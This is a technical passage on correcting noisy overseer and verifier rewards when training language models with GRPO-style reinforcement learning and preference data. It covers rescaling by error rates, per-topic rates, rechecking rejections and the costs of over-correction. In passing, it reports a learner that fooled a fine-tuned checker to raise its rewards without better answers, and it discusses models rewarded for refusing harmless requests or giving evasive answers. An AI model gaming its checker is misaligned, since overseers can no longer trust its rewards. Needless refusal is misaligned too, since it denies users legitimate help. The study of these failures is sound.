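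A low J also makes the correction harder to calibrate. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) gives a cautious bound on how many expert labels are needed. To be 95% sure of estimating J to within a tenth of its value, a company needs about 2,400 labelled answers of each kind when J is 0.6, and about 22,000 when J is 0.2.

### What group normalisation cancels

This correction has no effect under GRPO. Subtracting m from every reward lowers the group's average by m too, and dividing every reward by J divides the standard deviation by J, so both changes cancel when GRPO normalizes the rewards. With three approvals among eight answers, the advantages are 1.29 and −0.77 whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1.5 and −0.17.

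El Mansouri and colleagues point this out and change the normalisation. One of their methods builds on Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the average but doesn't divide. Subtracting m still has no effect there, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. If J is 0.7 and the penalty for moving away from the original model has their weight of 0.01, the correction is equivalent to lowering that weight to 0.007 and taking steps 1.4 times as long.

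For full GRPO, they divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect overseer's rewards would have had. If q is the average corrected reward in the group, the estimate is the square root of

```
variance of corrected rewards − [ q·f(1 − f) + (1 − q)·m(1 − m) ] / J²
```

In the example with three approvals, the advantages grow to 1.78 and −1.07. Both methods keep the answers in a group in the same order and change only the size of the training update.

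The table gives accuracy on a school mathematics test after training with the Dr. GRPO version. With perfect verdicts, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% and Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7%. AceMath is an existing reward model that rejected 39% of correct answers and approved 2% of wrong ones.

| Model | Source of errors | J | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Random flips | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
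| Qwen | Random flips | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen | Random flips | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Qwen | AceMath | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama | Random flips | 0.7 | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama | Random flips | 0.3 | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Llama | AceMath | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |

The correction helped every time, but perhaps not by removing the overseer's errors. Llama scored five points higher with flipped verdicts and the correction than with perfect verdicts, and restoring the perfect overseer's rewards cannot explain that gain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest a regularising effect. Alternatively, Llama may have learned better with longer steps and a weaker penalty, which the run with perfect verdicts lacked. In a shorter experiment, the gain survived the usual limits on how far one update can move the model but nearly vanished under a very tight limit, which fits this explanation.

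One comparison in the full GRPO experiments suggests how much the results may vary by chance. In one run, the researchers rescaled the rewards but kept ordinary normalisation, which by their own algebra should change nothing. With one reward model, accuracy was 76.5% without rescaling and 72.8% with it. Because the two runs should be equivalent, this 3.7-point drop more likely reflects chance or details of the code than harm from rescaling alone, which is the researchers' explanation. The drop is larger than the 2.7 points they gained when they also changed the divisor, and they used one fixed random seed.

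Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose a second correction that requires only the false-alarm rate. It gives each answer's push a weight that depends on the verdict. Weights of f for an approval and −(1 − f) for a rejection have the right property:

```
acceptable:    (1 − f)·f − f·(1 − f)    = 0
unacceptable:  m·f − (1 − m)·(1 − f)    = −J
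```

On average, the false alarms on acceptable answers cancel out, and training still discourages unacceptable answers. The correction doesn't divide by J, so the weights stay small when the overseer is poor. Cai and colleagues estimate f during training through an "appeal", in which a small language model rechecks some of the rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues apply the weights after normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them. With artificial false alarms that depended on an answer's format, the method scored 31.2, against 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

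### Error rates that differ by topic

All these methods use one set of error rates for every question. For the overseer who rejects every acceptable answer about household chemicals, J is 0.6 on average but −0.1 on chemicals. Rescaling with the average rates widens the gap on chemicals from −0.1 to −0.17, so training pushes the model harder in the wrong direction.

Zhu and Kang tested Cai and colleagues' second correction on errors tied to particular questions, and gave it the true error rates. With half the reference answers wrong, it did not consistently beat plain GRPO. On database queries with real human mistakes, models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3% below models trained on repaired labels, and one did significantly worse than with plain GRPO. Real verifiers' mistakes also seem to cluster by question. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Gupta and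 Joshi, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between failures in the same group, based on 24,998 groups of eight answers, though some questions may just be hard for everyone.

A company can estimate separate error rates for each topic. Answers to one prompt usually share a topic, so full normalisation cancels this correction too. Under Dr. GRPO, a topic with a J of 0.3 gets three times the boost of one with a J of 0.9, which evens out how fast the model learns them. The correction changes the ranking of answers only if the rates differ between answers to the same prompt. An example is the verifier that approves one correct method every time and another only half the time. If it never approves a wrong answer, counting each approval of the second method as 2 gives both methods the same average reward, and normalisation does not undo this.

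When J is zero, the formula divides by zero, and the verdicts carry no information about which answers are acceptable. When J is negative, the formula still works in principle. On chemicals, an approval would count as −9 and a rejection as 1, so acceptable answers would earn 1 on average and unacceptable ones 0. But the variance would be 100 times that of the original reward, and the correction helps only if J really is negative. If experts check 20 acceptable answers and find that the overseer rejected all of them, her true approval rate for acceptable answers could still be 14%. J would then be 0.04, and the reversed rewards would favour unacceptable answers. It is safer to ignore her verdicts on chemicals and collect fresh labels.

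Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, go further and estimate the two error rates for each answer separately. They train a reward model on mostly unreliable ratings, plus a small set of clean ones equal to 5% of the data. A second network chooses error rates so that the corrected ratings resemble the clean ratings of similar answers. Training then replaces the usual loss for an approved answer with

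```
[ (1 − m)·loss if acceptable − f·loss if unacceptable ] / J
```

and uses a matching formula for rejected answers. On a set of safety ratings, the reward model explained 65% of the variation in the true labels without correction, 69% with a single error rate and 80% with separate rates. The researchers had generated the errors so that their rate varied from answer to answer, which favours a method built for that case. The method also requires J to be positive for every answer, so it could not repair the verdicts on chemicals.

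Language models trained with the corrected reward model were safer. Qwen3-8B's score on one safety test rose from 0.67 to 0.79. Pan and colleagues report only safety scores, so some of the improvement may have come from the models refusing harmless requests.

### Rechecking likely false alarms

When the overseer rejects every answer to a prompt, the advantages are all zero, so rescaling them has no effect. A second check can still help because it changes individual verdicts. Gupta and Joshi report that the small model Xu and colleagues use to recheck rejections adds 6% to the time per training step, while the second checker Huang and colleagues used adds 25.7% to training time.

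Rechecking only rejections can remove false alarms but can also create wrongful approvals. If the second check overturns a share s of the false alarms and a share w of the justified rejections,

```
change in J = s·f − w·(1 − m)
```

Suppose the first verifier rejects 14% of correct answers and never approves a wrong one, and the second check overturns 90% of the mistaken rejections. J, the share of correct answers approved minus the share of wrong answers approved, rises as long as the second check overturns fewer than 12.6% of the rejections of wrong answers. If the first verifier rejects only 2% of correct answers, that limit falls to 1.8%. Gupta and Joshi report that Xu and colleagues' checker has no published rate of wrongful approval. They also describe a fine-tuned language-model checker that the learner found a way to fool, so that the learner's rewards rose but its answers didn't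 improve.

*Confident learning* looks for suspect labels without a second overseer. Engineers train a model on part of the labelled data and have it predict the labels of the rest. They flag an example when the model predicts a different label with at least its usual confidence for that label, then remove or recheck the example. This can find slips, because similar examples have different labels. It would miss the false alarms about chemicals, since a model trained on the overseer's labels would learn to reject those answers too.

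### Noise-robust preference training

Similar methods exist for data in which raters choose between two answers. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how likely each recorded preference is to be correct and gives doubtful ones less weight. In one example, the prompt asked for only a single number from 1 to 14. The preferred answer began with the right number but continued with a long series of unrelated problems and solutions. RE-PO estimated about a 4% chance that this label was correct. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also lets the chance of a reversed preference vary between examples.

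A simpler approach assumes that raters reverse their choice at random with a fixed probability ε. This is the same rescaling as before, with both error rates equal to ε:

```
corrected share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)
```

If raters are overcautious, this correction makes matters worse, because it treats the minority's choices as slips even when only the minority judged the answer correctly. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an evasive answer, and the company assumes that one choice in five is a random slip. The corrected share is 83%, and the evasive answer's lead in score grows from 0.85 to 1.61. With the penalty weight of 0.1 from the earlier example, training would multiply the odds of evasion by nearly ten million instead of 4,800.

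### The risk of correcting too much

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, are wrong. Some of these labels may reflect reasonable disagreement, so a company that trusted the figure could discard many sound judgements.

Overestimating the false-alarm rate does little harm when it only rescales rewards. If the true rate is 30% and the company believes it is 50%, the reward gap between acceptable and unacceptable answers becomes 1.5 instead of 1, but the ranking is unchanged. The ranking reverses only if the estimated J turns negative. Relabelling is riskier, because each wrongly overturned intervention removes a warning about real harm.

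In the earlier example, the coding assistant's overseer intervened 1,000 times, needlessly in 700 cases. The company wants to cancel the needless penalties before training. If leaving a harmful action unpenalised is 20 times as bad as penalising a harmless one, cancelling a penalty makes sense only when the chance that it was a false alarm exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. A second checker has a strict setting, which cancels 60% of the false alarms and 1% of the justified penalties, and a lenient setting, which cancels 95% and 10% respectively.

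The company's audit ran more mild-looking actions than dangerous-looking ones. If its engineers forget to weight the results to correct for this, they will conclude that 86% of the interventions were false alarms instead of 70%.

| Penalties cancelled | False alarms left | Harmful actions unpenalised | Loss the company expects | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 0 | 860 | 700 |
| Strict setting | 280 | 3 | 372 | 340 |
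| Lenient setting | 35 | 30 | 323 | 635 |
| All | 0 | 300 | 2,800 | 6,000 |

The company chooses the lenient setting, which nearly doubles its loss compared with the strict one. The lenient setting is better only if more than 84% of the interventions are false alarms. Checking label accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because the lenient setting leaves only 65 wrong labels and the strict one leaves 283.

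False alarms and wrongful approvals can do unequal harm even when no one's safety is at stake. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a small model on mathematics with artificial grading errors and averaged the results of three runs. Rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered the model's score from 48.4 to 47.8, while approving 10% of wrong ones lowered it to 46.8 and approving 5% lowered it to 47.6. On these figures, a recheck that eliminated a 10% false-alarm rate but introduced a 5% rate of wrongful approval would raise J from 0.90 to 0.95 without improving the model.
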